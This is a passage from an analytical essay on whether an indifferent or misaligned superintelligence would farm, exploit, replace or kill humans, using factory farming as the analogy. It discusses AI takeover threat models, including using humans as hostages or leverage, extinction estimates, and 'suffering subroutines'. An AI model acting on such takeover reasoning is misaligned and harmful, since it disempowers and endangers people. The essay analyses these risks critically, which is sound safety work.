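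The opposing view is that no plausible future contains both such AI and factory farms. AI progress may stall, but if it continues, people who hold this view expect machines that outperform humans at everything, including politics and persuasion. They argue that machines able to invent perfect cultivated meat would not then lose to the farm lobby in Florida. Many of them also expect digital minds, which don't eat, to replace biological humans as the main force in the world. A company that wanted to mine Venus, for example, would send robots and so would not need chicken farms there. At least one person puts the chance that farming ends at about 99%.

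Much of this disagreement is about what will happen to the humans who eat farmed animals. The 32% estimate assumes that humans as we know them still exist, while the Venus argument assumes that humans no longer matter much. If farming ended because its customers had lost power or disappeared, that would not be evidence of whether they would have accepted a substitute.

The Venus argument is convincing for space but much less convincing for Earth, where humans might go on living as they like for centuries. Someone attached to real meat could ignore an AI that recommended the cultivated kind, or find another AI that agreed with them. And 99% seems far too high, because if nobody can predict which laws or tastes will survive the arrival of superintelligence, we can't be nearly certain that the taste for farmed meat will disappear.

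The 13% figure is weak evidence too, because hardly anyone has tasted cultivated meat. People's enthusiasm for natural food hasn't stopped them from buying fast-growing chickens. Tastes could change a lot once people are familiar with the product.

*What could AI mean for animals?*, an earlier newsletter from a funder of farm animal welfare work, takes a position between the two. Its near-term outlook is pessimistic because farms are already using AI to raise output. One shrimp producer increased its output per acre by 50% with the help of a Microsoft system, presumably by crowding the shrimps. The newsletter's long-term outlook is a little more hopeful, because an animal's body limits how efficient a farm can become, whereas cells offer more freedom to design something better. The newsletter also notes that the world is already rich enough to end factory farming many times over.

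How long people keep using an animal depends on exactly what they want from it. Most farmers wanted their fields ploughed and didn't mind what pulled the plough, so they replaced their animals once a machine did the job better. Some meat eaters want flesh from an animal that has lived, which meat grown in a tank can't provide. If an AI kept humans, how long it did so would likewise depend on exactly what it wanted from them.

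People who still want meat from real animals may not care whether those animals lived well. Some advocates hope that if AI makes people rich enough, they will pay for farms where animals live well, since the cost would be trivial to them. This might happen, particularly if the only remaining customers are those who care where their meat comes from. But crate-free pork would cost only slightly more, and that has not been enough to get most American sows out of crates.

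## Does use by an indifferent agent tend toward suffering? The theoretical argument

Sows in crates are only one case, and the argument about AI needs a much more general claim, that when any agent keeps sentient beings for use and gives their welfare no weight, the way of keeping them that uses the fewest resources tends to make them miserable. Evidence from farms can't establish this on its own, since humans run all farms. A simple economic model supports part of the claim.

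### When an indifferent keeper provides welfare

Suppose an agent keeps a being that produces something it wants, and chooses the being's living conditions to maximise:

profit = value of output − cost of keeping the being

Profit here can be any measure, monetary or not, of how far the agent gets towards its goal, minus the resources it uses. The being's welfare isn't in the formula, so the agent considers it only where it affects output or resource use.

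Let welfare run from 0, a terrible life, to 10, an excellent one. At 0, the being produces 100 units and costs 50 to keep, and each additional point of welfare costs 1 unit to provide. The agent's choice then depends on what a point of welfare does to output:

| Effect of each point of welfare on output | Profit at 0 | Profit at 5 | Profit at 10 | Welfare the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
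| Adds 3 units | 50 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| No effect | 50 | 45 | 40 | 0 |
| Removes 2 units | 50 | 35 | 20 | 0 |

The agent provides welfare only when doing so raises its profit, and even a tiny difference in profit can decide the choice. If each point of welfare added 0.9 units of output and still cost 1, an excellent life would yield a profit of 49 and a terrible one 50, so the agent would choose the terrible life for about 2% more profit. If welfare cost nothing and had no effect on output, the agent would have no reason to prefer any level of it, and how well the being lived would depend on luck.

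All three rows can apply to the same animal. Vaccinating a hen against a disease that stops her laying belongs in the first row. A nest probably belongs in the second, since caged hens lay well without one. Extra floor space usually belongs in the third, because it leaves room for fewer hens. An indifferent farmer would provide only the vaccine, which is roughly what happens on battery farms. McInerney's curve shows the same pattern, with welfare and output first rising together and then conflicting.

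The model also assumes that the agent finds the most profitable choice, which human farmers often fail to do. In Dawkins's experiment with broilers, some sheds lost far more birds than others, even though dead birds earn nothing. A more capable keeper would prevent most of those deaths even if it didn't care about chickens, so farm suffering caused by incompetence is a poor guide to what an AI would do.

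### Variables left out of an objective

Welfare in the table always ends up at 0 or 10. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short comment on the risks of AI. He wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. According to AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, Russell was worried about machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of a goal that doesn't quite match human values, and he thought it irrelevant whether the machines were conscious.

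The word "often" matters because an agent has no reason to move a variable that doesn't affect its objective. The extreme can also be a high value. For example, broiler farmers who want faster growth may keep the lights on for most of the night, which is more light than is good for the birds.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this idea into theorems. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and total utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model caps the sum of the squares of the four values at 100.

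Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, for a total of 16, and that none of them can go below zero. The designer tells the robot to maximise revenue and engagement, since those are easier to measure:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
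| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The starting values are invented, but the designer's utility also rises and then falls in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation. The robot makes the designer better off at first, so anyone who judged it by its early results would think it was working.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes eventually settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so the state wouldn't be final.

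Their second theorem is about how bad the result can be for the human. Pick any level of utility, however low. The robot will eventually push utility down to that level or below it if two conditions hold:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. This is a loose version of the mathematical condition, which is that the set of states that are both possible and at least that good is compact.
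- At least one missing attribute can fall far enough.

Under some technical assumptions, the first condition holds if, for example, each further gain in an attribute matters less to the human than the last, relative to the resources it requires.

These theorems don't directly apply to hens, because the utility in them belongs to the human who gives the instructions, and the hens' welfare counts only if that human cares about it. The first theorem can be adapted by treating welfare as one more missing attribute. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that all the attributes compete for limited resources, so that lowering one always leaves room to raise another. This excludes cases in the first row of the earlier table, such as vaccines, where better welfare increases output. The theorem still fits nests and floor space.

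The argument gives a useful way of thinking about welfare laws. Requiring a certain amount of space for each hen raises the minimum, and a profit-maximising farmer must then provide that much but has no reason to provide more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. The robot could leave everything outside its objective as it found it, or the human could keep revising the objective as the results come in. Revision works only if the robot doesn't prevent it and doesn't change the world faster than the human can react. Since the 1960s, voters and campaigners have in effect been revising farmers' objectives, which hens could not have done themselves.

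### Unprotected welfare and actual misery

These results support only the weak conclusion that an indifferent agent's objective doesn't protect the welfare of the beings it keeps. Premise 3 of the argument about AI needs the stronger claim that such beings are likely to suffer so much that they would be better off not existing. This doesn't follow even if their welfare is driven to a minimum, because the minimum may be a dull but tolerable life. In the website example, diversity and wellbeing fell to zero, but total utility was only 12% lower than at the start.

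A newer paper makes the gap easier to see. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent of this kind causes a catastrophe unless its designers have put an enormous amount of information about their preferences into the goal. The minimum number of bits is:

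bits needed ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D

Here p is the chance, averaged over the situations a capable agent might be in, that it could bring about the single easiest outcome if it tried. D measures how much better the designers want the result to be than what an arbitrary goal would produce. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal scores about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designers then have to supply at least 4 billion bits. The formula unrealistically assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives the agent no information about any other, although Marklund and colleagues argue that relaxing this assumption may not help much.

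This strengthens the weak conclusion, because it suggests that adding a rule or two about welfare to an agent's goal wouldn't be enough. But the "catastrophe" here is a world worth about zero, which counts as one because today's world is worth much more. Outcomes score between −1 and 1, and the vast majority score close to zero, with only a few strongly positive or negative, so an agent with an arbitrary goal tends to produce one near zero. Marklund and colleagues accept that far worse outcomes are possible, for instance if an agent maximised the exact opposite of what its designers wanted, but those aren't the catastrophes they mean. To keep the mathematics simple, they also assume that the best arbitrary goal does no worse than zero on average.

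Most outcomes presumably score near zero because they contain no sentient beings, whereas a farm always contains some. The strong conclusion therefore depends on the unusual outcomes in which an indifferent agent keeps sentient beings, and the theorems don't establish how those beings fare. It needs the further assumptions that conditions that take few resources to provide are mostly bad for evolved creatures, and that pain continues to signal harm.

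The case for the first assumption is that an evolved creature needs many things to be right at once. Suppose a good life requires ten conditions, such as a bearable temperature, company and something to do, and the setting that uses the fewest resources for each has an 80% chance of being acceptable. If the chances are independent, all ten will be acceptable only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Sotala and Gloor call this the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike but every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. They also cite psychological research in which bad events affected people more strongly and for longer than good ones.

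The calculation exaggerates the problem, because one bad condition doesn't have to ruin a whole life. Roadnight kept pigs cheaply in paddocks, and they seem to have done well. Sotala and Gloor also mention a study in which people living in slums were more satisfied with their lives than one might expect and took pleasure in their families and in prayer. However, that study mainly measured how people judged their lives, which can differ from how they feel day to day, and an AI that kept humans might not let them have families.

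A better reason to expect conditions that take few resources to provide to be bad is that a keeper can often serve the purpose of a creature's desire without satisfying the desire. Wild hens needed a hidden nest to protect their eggs. On a farm, the eggs roll onto a conveyor belt where no fox can reach them, so the farmer has no use for the nest, but the hen still wants one. Vitamin D supplements likewise removed the farmer's need to give hens sunlight. As keepers become more capable, they find more of these replacements, and each one moves some part of welfare from the first row of the table to the second. Marklund and colleagues similarly find that the danger comes from competence, and that an agent with limited capabilities can make things better than they were. A more capable farmer would lose fewer hens to disease but might also give them less of what they want.

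The second assumption concerns pain. Sotala and Gloor think that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and that it may be the simplest way to do so. An animal with a sore leg rests it, the leg heals and the pain stops. A lame broiler can rest too, but its legs may get worse as it grows heavier, so the pain continues even though the bird can do nothing about the cause. The farmer has a reason to remove the cause only if the lost output is worth more than the remedy costs.

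Both assumptions are plausible for animals and humans as they are now, but much less so if the keeper can redesign the beings it keeps.

### An AI that values symmetry

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this reasoning to humans in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website of their book about AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a superhuman AI that values symmetry. Human bodies are symmetrical, and humans make symmetrical things such as car wheels, but they argue that this is not a reason to expect the AI to look after humans, because it could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical.

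Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that the AI values an odd kind of symmetry that humans really have to an exceptional degree. This still wouldn't protect the people alive today. The AI could clone the most symmetrical person or engineer more symmetrical ones, as farmers bred hens to lay more eggs. It also wouldn't let them wander about, because storing them compactly and with few resources would leave more for making symmetrical humans. "Probably they wind up in farms," they write. Even farmers who know their cattle individually don't let them choose their own mates, since breeding affects profits.

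Yudkowsky and Soares think hens get better conditions only when somebody with power cares about them at least a little, and that wanting their eggs is no substitute. They make the same objection to plans for an AI that values truth or beauty. Such an AI might keep people because they produce truths, but the happy, free people alive today wouldn't be the most efficient way to produce them.

This is a very good argument for the weak conclusion. An AI that wanted something from humans but didn't care how they fared would treat them well only when that happened to serve its goal. Farms vaccinate hens, for example, because disease reduces production, but it would take many more such coincidences to give humans anything like the lives they want.

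The example is weaker evidence that the humans would suffer. An AI that wanted symmetrical bodies could keep them unconscious, which would stop them struggling and scarring themselves. It might even prefer to freeze them. Farmers can't do either with hens, which have to be alive and awake to lay eggs. Whether the humans suffered would depend on whether the AI needed them to be conscious, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that it would. They conclude that there is no real chance of the AI keeping humans "healthy and happy and free", and they consider it unlikely to keep them at all.

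### Do efficient solutions involve suffering?

Ben West's argument about laziness suggests that cases like the hen's are exceptions. West used to expect the future to be bad, partly because vitamins and antibiotics had made it possible to crowd so many animals indoors. Someone he met for lunch in 2014 persuaded him otherwise. In outline, the reasoning is:

1. People are generally lazy rather than evil, so they cause suffering only when it saves them effort.
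2. The most efficient solutions to problems don't seem to involve suffering.
3. As technology improves, people will therefore adopt solutions that involve less of it.
4. People will also make a small effort to prevent suffering, and the effort required will shrink.

West's examples include slavery as well as meat. People enslaved others for their labour, and at the time only a conscious being could harvest cocoa. Once machines that aren't conscious can do it well enough, nobody gains anything from the slave's consciousness. He supports the fourth step by pointing out that some people pay extra for chocolate made without slavery, while no sizeable group pays extra for chocolate made with it.

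The first step applies to an indifferent agent, which has no more desire to hurt anyone than a lazy person has. The fourth doesn't, because such an agent wouldn't make even a small effort to prevent suffering. So the argument depends on whether the second step is true.

The history of farm horses supports West's argument over the long run. But the most efficient method available at a given time can involve more suffering than the one before, as it did when farmers moved hens into cages. Efficiency also doesn't always reduce the demand for forced labour. The cotton gin made cotton much cheaper to clean, and American planters responded by using far more enslaved people to grow it. West's argument therefore works best when a machine replaces everything a being does. If a machine replaces only part of that work, the rest may become more valuable.

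In West's examples, the user wanted a physical result, and the worker's mind was just a means of getting it. But some uses require a mind. A researcher studying how frightened people behave needs a subject that responds as a frightened person would, and a sadist needs a victim who suffers. The more uses there are for suffering itself, or for minds that can suffer, the weaker the second step becomes. West accepts that his argument isn't conclusive, and it doesn't rule out suffering in such cases. But it is a good reason to doubt that efficiency by itself leads to misery, since maintaining consciousness takes a lot of resources, which are wasted if the user only wants a field ploughed.

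### Would useful minds be content?

If an agent did need working minds, it might still have a reason to keep them happy. The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future economy run by brain emulations ("ems"), computer copies of particular human brains. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson said that wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of an em's existence. Most ems would be copies of the few hundred most suitable humans, and most would be "spurs", which last only a few hours before they end or retire.

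Hanson expects ems to be generally happy even though they would spend most of their time working. The reviewer Bayesian Investor (2016) also takes most ems in Hanson's scenario to be fairly comfortable, and doubts that they would need charity more than poor people do today. If Hanson is right, minds used for thinking belong in the first row of the table, because they work better when they feel well. They would then differ significantly from hens, whose frustration does not make their eggs worse.

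Nick Bostrom is less confident than Hanson that economic pressure would favor happy minds. According to Sotala and Gloor, he argues that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive, at least in some jobs. He imagines someone running on a steep treadmill with no break until they die in 49 years. Sotala and Gloor add that Hanson's optimism depends on economic pressure happening to favor wellbeing, and that he gives no reason to expect happiness if it doesn't.

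It may also be a mistake to infer how ems would feel from how people feel in similar conditions. According to a passage quoted in Qualia Computing's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), it would be easy to give a digital mind the equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. The workers' owners could set their moods directly, and would choose whichever mood was most profitable for each job. An em could then feel good or bad regardless of its virtual surroundings.

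Whether an indifferent agent would make the minds it uses suffer probably depends on the work it wants from them. Sotala and Gloor cite a theory in psychology that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing when afraid, whereas positive ones encourage people to play, explore and build skills. An agent that wanted inventions would have reason to make the minds happy, while one that wanted a dial watched might get better results if they were mildly anxious.

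The choice of which people to copy could matter as much as their mood. A critic writing for Econlib (2016) asks why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, since only a tiny sample would be copied anyway. Choosing people who don't mind monotony would be a faster version of Muir's breeding of hens that didn't peck each other to death. It could prevent a lot of suffering, or it could select people who keep working while they suffer. The employer would be satisfied with either outcome if the same work got done.

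### Removing the capacity to suffer

A keeper with enough control over biology could go further and remove the ability to suffer. Ethicists have debated a modest version of this since researchers in Canada accidentally bred a strain of blind chickens in 1984. The blind birds pecked each other less than sighted birds did, and crowding stressed them less. Paul Thompson, an agricultural ethicist, called this kind of change "disenhancement".

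Others have proposed targeting pain directly. In 2009 the philosopher Adam Shriver suggested engineering livestock to lack certain brain enzymes, so that they would still react to injuries but wouldn't suffer from them. The extreme case is a hypothetical animal with so little brain that it can't feel anything, which would be more like a plant that grows meat than like a chicken. If an AI did this to the humans it kept, they wouldn't suffer, and the result would be about as bad as extinction rather than worse, though most people would still find it horrifying.

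This possibility weakens the strong conclusion considerably, but an indifferent agent wouldn't remove suffering for its own sake. The table applies here too, so the agent would make the change only if it were profitable. Blindness might be profitable because it reduces pecking, which costs farmers money. Removing a caged hen's desire for a nest would bring in nothing if she lays just as well without a nest. Pain can also be useful to the keeper, since an animal that can't feel a wound won't protect it. The most profitable design might therefore keep pain and remove only the reactions that reduce profit.

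Removing one capacity can also cause other kinds of suffering. A blind hen may be calmer in a crowd but may struggle to find food or startle more easily. Ethicists disagree about whether such animals suffer less overall. Researchers still keep the 1984 strain and were publishing work on its fear responses in October 2026.

After four decades, blind hens remain mainly a research subject, and farmers still trim beaks. This might be because trimming is cheap and works on the breeds they already have, in which case an indifferent AI could make the same choice. But people also find the idea of blind hens repugnant, and critics say it violates the animals' dignity. An AI indifferent to humans would have no such scruples about altering them, so it might remove their capacity to suffer where farmers wouldn't do the same for hens.

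## Would a superintelligence have any use for humans?

An AI would breed or redesign humans only if it had some reason to keep them. The standard objection to the comparison with farming is that a superintelligence would have no such reason, because it could get whatever humans provide more efficiently in some other way. On this view, it would have no more reason to farm people than a modern farmer has to plough with horses. If so, premise 5 is false regardless of how badly farms treat hens.

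### Cows, horses and spare parts

Nate Soares raises the objection in reply to the point that humans haven't killed all the cows. He thinks cows survive largely because nobody can yet take one apart and build something more useful from the pieces. Once people can grow meat well, cow numbers may collapse as horse numbers did when cars arrived. The remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around. Soares expects an AI to deal with humans only until it can rearrange their atoms into something that serves it better.

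This adds a condition to the model of an indifferent keeper. In that model, keeping a being was worthwhile if its output was worth more than its upkeep. But a capable agent would also consider what else it could do with the same land, energy and materials:

value of output − cost of keeping > profit from the best other use of the same resources

Suppose a person produces 100 units of value and uses 50, leaving a surplus of 50. If a machine built and run with the same resources would leave a surplus of 500, a superintelligence would lose 450 units by keeping the person instead. Hens are worth keeping by this comparison today because nobody has a cheaper way of turning grain into eggs.

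Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* (If Anyone Builds It) that a human and an AI playing chess as a team beat a human alone but lose to an AI alone. Doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI alone. Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the argument that a superintelligence would still value human advice for its variety. They think it could get more variety by designing many different AI minds, which would also need less energy.

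Chess is a narrow game, and teams of humans and computers beat computers alone for some years, so people can stay useful for a while after machines overtake them. The claim about energy is a prediction about future hardware, because a human brain runs on about 20 watts and a single high-end AI chip uses several hundred. But since the brain can run on so little power, it would be surprising if a superintelligence could never build hardware as efficient.

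### Humans as a power station

In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep humans in pods to generate heat and electricity. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites this as an example of overlooking more efficient alternatives. A rough calculation shows how inefficient the plan is.

A person lying in a pod needs about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, or 2.3 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Nearly all of it leaves the body as heat, so the machines get back no more energy than they put in. They also get it in a form that is hard to use. With the body at 37°C (310 kelvin) and the surroundings at 20°C (293 kelvin), physics limits the share of the heat that any engine can turn into electricity:

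- maximum share = 1 − 293 ÷ 310 ≈ 5.5%
- electricity per person per day = 2.3 kWh × 5.5% ≈ 0.13 kWh

Burning the food in a power station that is 40% efficient would produce about 0.9 kWh, seven times as much.

Making the humans work is better, but still far less efficient than using solar panels. Someone who pedals a generator at 75 watts for eight hours produces 0.6 kWh. Muscles turn roughly a quarter of the energy they use into work, so the pedalling takes an extra 2.4 kWh of food, bringing the day's total to 4.7 kWh. The machines get back about 13% of that. If crops store 1% of the sunlight falling on a field as food, which is a generous estimate, the whole process turns about 0.13% of the sunlight into electricity. An ordinary solar panel converts about 20%, roughly 150 times as much.

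In the film, the machines can't use solar panels because humans have darkened the sky, but without sunlight no crops could grow to feed the people in the pods. The machines also have a form of fusion, which would make the people unnecessary as a source of power.

### Two forecasts from one premise

A superintelligence that has no use for humans won't farm them, but Soares expects it to kill them. It could use the energy stored in living things, and if it captured the Sun's output, the Earth would freeze even if the AI left people alone. Humans might also build another superintelligence, which could become a rival. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Yudkowsky call extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival.

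An essay from 2025, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, accepts that humans would be useless to a superintelligence but reaches nearly the opposite forecast:

1. Factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of extracting something useful from them.
2. A mature superintelligence would have nothing to extract from humans, so it would have no such reason to keep them in bad conditions.
3. Once it had overwhelming power, keeping humans alive and comfortable would take a tiny share of its resources.
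4. If it cared about them even slightly, they would therefore survive and could live well, but without power.

AI systems might get the slight concern in the last step from the human writing they learn from, or from partly successful attempts to give them good values. The essay compares this to how people would probably treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Few would let it die out if saving it took almost no resources and posed no risk. Humans would still lose almost all of the roughly 4 billion galaxies within reach, and would never have the resources to become as capable as the AIs in charge.

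The second step is a good reply to the comparison with hens, whose conditions are bad because people want cheap eggs. But being useless would not protect humans without the concern in the fourth step. The egg industry, for example, kills most male chicks because it has no use for them.

Sparing the Earth would take very little of a superintelligence's resources. The planet receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion, and argues that a billionaire won't give you $77 just because they can afford it. One answer is that billionaires can't pay everyone who might ask, whereas humanity as a whole is a single, conspicuous case, but this helps only if the AI has some motive to be generous.

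Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts rough numbers on this. It estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and cost it less than a billionth of its eventual resources. It puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to do so at about 85%, and the chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough at about 20%. The motive might fail if the AI were in a great hurry or racing against other AIs. So:

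chance that a small motive exists and is enough ≈ 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 70%

After adding other causes of death, such as fighting during a takeover, the post estimates a 25% chance of extinction if misaligned AIs take over. Its expected death toll is about half the people alive at the time.

A reader who found the reasoning sensible put the chance of even a little concern at no more than 10 to 15%, which would reduce the 70% to around 10%. The post describes itself as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and none of these figures is based on measurements. They are useful mainly for showing that the disagreement is about whether the AI would care at all, and much less about the resources needed to keep humans.

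The two forecasts are also closer than they look. A commenter on the essay objected that an AI in a hurry might turn the living world into computers before it had a way to save people. The essay's author conceded that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone alive today die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. This would still preserve the future of humanity in the author's sense.

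### Work that machines can't do yet

Both forecasts are about a mature superintelligence. Less advanced AIs might need people for some time, and some uses for humans don't depend on people being good at anything.

AI systems still can't do most freelance projects as well as a professional, even projects done entirely on a computer. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a test of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. Human evaluators judge whether each AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best AI agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 met it on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

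Humans also have to mark the test. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a redesigned bathroom with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which current AIs don't do reliably.

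Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could replace the professionals, because the projects are well defined and self-contained. Still, the best score rose sixfold in less than a year. These results are good evidence that AI needs people now, but we can't infer much from them about what a superintelligence would need.

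People may stay useful longer in physical work. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to direct human workers before robots can run factories on their own, because directing people only requires AI to get better at thinking. They argue this could increase physical output tenfold within a few years.

An AI that killed everyone too early might be unable to make computer chips or maintain a power grid. AI Impacts notes that an AI could have robot hands as good as human ones and still lack the skills, and that humans would easily notice it practising them. An AI that seized power before it had those skills would therefore have a strong reason to keep some people working.

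This stage might not last long. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour. The robot would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The calculation leaves out electricity and repairs, and nobody sells such a robot yet. But once someone does, the main limit on replacing workers will be how fast factories can build more robots.

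If human labour stayed useful for only five or ten years, an AI would have no reason to breed people for it, since a child takes longer than that to grow up. For the same reason, American farmers mostly stopped breeding horses while the existing ones were still pulling ploughs. The AI might force people who were already alive to work in terrible conditions, but it wouldn't raise generation after generation as farmers do with hens.

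### Trade

Some economists expect people to find work however capable AI becomes, because of comparative advantage. In David Ricardo's example, England needs 100 hours of work to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine. Portugal needs 90 and 80, so it is better at both. If each country makes one unit of each, the total is 390 hours. If England makes two units of cloth and Portugal two of wine, they get the same goods for 360 hours, and both can gain by trading. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people can likewise specialise and trade with AIs. However, its author accepts a reader's point that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work, but not that it will pay enough for them to eat.

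*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* raises a deeper problem with applying this to a superintelligence. Ricardo's countries can refuse to trade and live on what they make themselves. A dictator who conquered Portugal would still want the Portuguese to make wine, but wouldn't have to pay them for it. Horses couldn't refuse either. One reader adds that help can be worth less than nothing, as when a toddler offers to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients.

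People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks this is because ants can't understand an offer, even though their work could be useful. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which might cost $3 as sugar. She estimates that for $5 a day they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, and they could also reach inside pipes. An AI could talk to humans, so Grace expects people to remain useful for some niche tasks for a while, though she accepts that AI systems may eventually do everything that humans can.

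Bees are a more hopeful example. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* observes that humans could wipe out bees but have a selfish reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops. Wild bees do this in the course of their ordinary lives, so the people who benefit have no reason to confine them. Humans would be in the same position only if ordinary human life produced something an AI needed, and only until the AI found another source, just as bees would be less safe if robots could pollinate crops.

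An AI would probably trade with humans until it could take what it wanted by force. After that, it would make people who were still useful work for it, as humans do with horses, instead of trading with them.

### Specimens and hostages

A superintelligence might study humans to learn how evolved minds behave, perhaps to predict what any aliens it met would be like. Humans are the only species it could observe that has built a technological civilisation. But an AI can copy knowledge, so once it had scanned enough brains and archives, living people would add little, and it could test its theories on creatures designed for the purpose. Living humans might therefore be useful as specimens for only a few years or decades, while simulated humans could remain useful for much longer.

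An AI could also keep humans because someone else cares about them. During a takeover, it might threaten one group of people to control another. Later, it might hope that a rival AI or aliens would pay it to keep humans alive, which Redwood Research lists as a possible motive.

How the humans fared would depend on the deal. If the buyers would pay more for healthy and happy humans, treating them well would raise the AI's profit, as vaccinating hens raises a farmer's. If the AI instead wanted to extort something by threatening to hurt people, it would use their suffering as leverage, and the result could be worse than death.

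Humans could stay valuable as hostages for as long as somebody was willing to pay for them, possibly a very long time if the buyers were in another galaxy. In the meantime, storing scans of human brains would be cheaper than feeding people. One of the post's readers also doubts that there would be many buyers, because they would have to care about humans in particular, and kind aliens might be satisfied with a trillion happy beings of some other sort.

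### Goals that are about humans

If an AI's goal is about humans themselves, rather than something they produce, it can't replace them with something that uses fewer resources. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that an AI that valued simple explanations would love humans because they are so good at finding them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats this as the same mistake as expecting an AI that values symmetry to protect people, since the AI could build something better at producing what it values.

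AI systems encounter people constantly during training, so a misaligned AI might end up with some preference about them, though not the one its designers intended. Redwood Research thinks such a preference is unlikely to lead an AI to kill people or change them beyond recognition, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific. Satisfying a preference about humans might not even require real people. One reader imagines an AI that wants praise and gets it from crude simulated humans who tell it "amazing work" all day.

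If an AI did want real humans, it would keep them for as long as it had that goal. It could still be indifferent to their welfare, in which case premises 4 and 5 would both be true indefinitely. Pugs may be a better precedent for this than hens. People want the pugs themselves, and breeders have given them such flat faces that many struggle to breathe. But most owners love their pugs and take them to the vet, while an indifferent AI would give humans medical care only if its goal required it.

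Sotala and Gloor are more worried about an AI whose goals match human values in most respects but contain a serious flaw. Human values have included some cruel priorities. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might give women improper dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to values like these might keep humans alive and let them suffer for the sake of some principle. Sotala and Gloor think a small mistake in a plan for utopia could cause far more suffering than an AI with completely alien goals would.

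### Could the substitutes suffer?

A tractor feels nothing, so a farm that replaced its horses with one no longer had working animals that could suffer. The substitution objection is reassuring about suffering only if an AI's substitutes for people would also feel nothing, and some of them might be able to suffer.

Sotala and Gloor discuss "suffering subroutines", which are parts of a larger system that can themselves suffer. Their reasoning is roughly:

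1. A superintelligence divides its work among many smaller agents, such as robots and programs without bodies.
2. It builds these agents in whatever way best serves its goals.
3. Pain may be the simplest way of guiding their behaviour, as it may have been in animals.
4. Humans evolved empathy for reasons that might not apply to a single dominant AI, which doesn't need to get along with anyone.
5. The AI might therefore create huge numbers of workers that sometimes suffer, and have no reason to prevent it.

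The third step is the weakest. Evolution can only modify existing nervous systems, whereas an engineer can design a mind from scratch. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds motivated by "gradients of bliss". They would avoid damage because it felt less good, but they would never feel bad. But an indifferent AI would build such minds only if they worked at least as well as minds that feel pain.

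How much suffering an AI might cause also depends on what suffering requires, which nobody knows. If very simple programs can suffer, an AI that took no care to avoid it could cause suffering in nearly everything it built, but suffering might be rare if it requires a particular kind of self-model.

Making an AI care about humans wouldn't be enough to protect these workers. Sotala and Gloor point out that an AI programmed to care only about humans, or about minds very similar to theirs, could be indifferent to the suffering of everything else. The humans it cared for might live comfortably off the work of miserable programs, much as kind people today eat eggs from caged hens.

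Even an AI that cared about all suffering might accept some of it. By one estimate, 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost with each second of delay in colonising space. An AI that believed this figure and weighed total happiness against total suffering might build robots that suffer if designing ones that don't would take longer.

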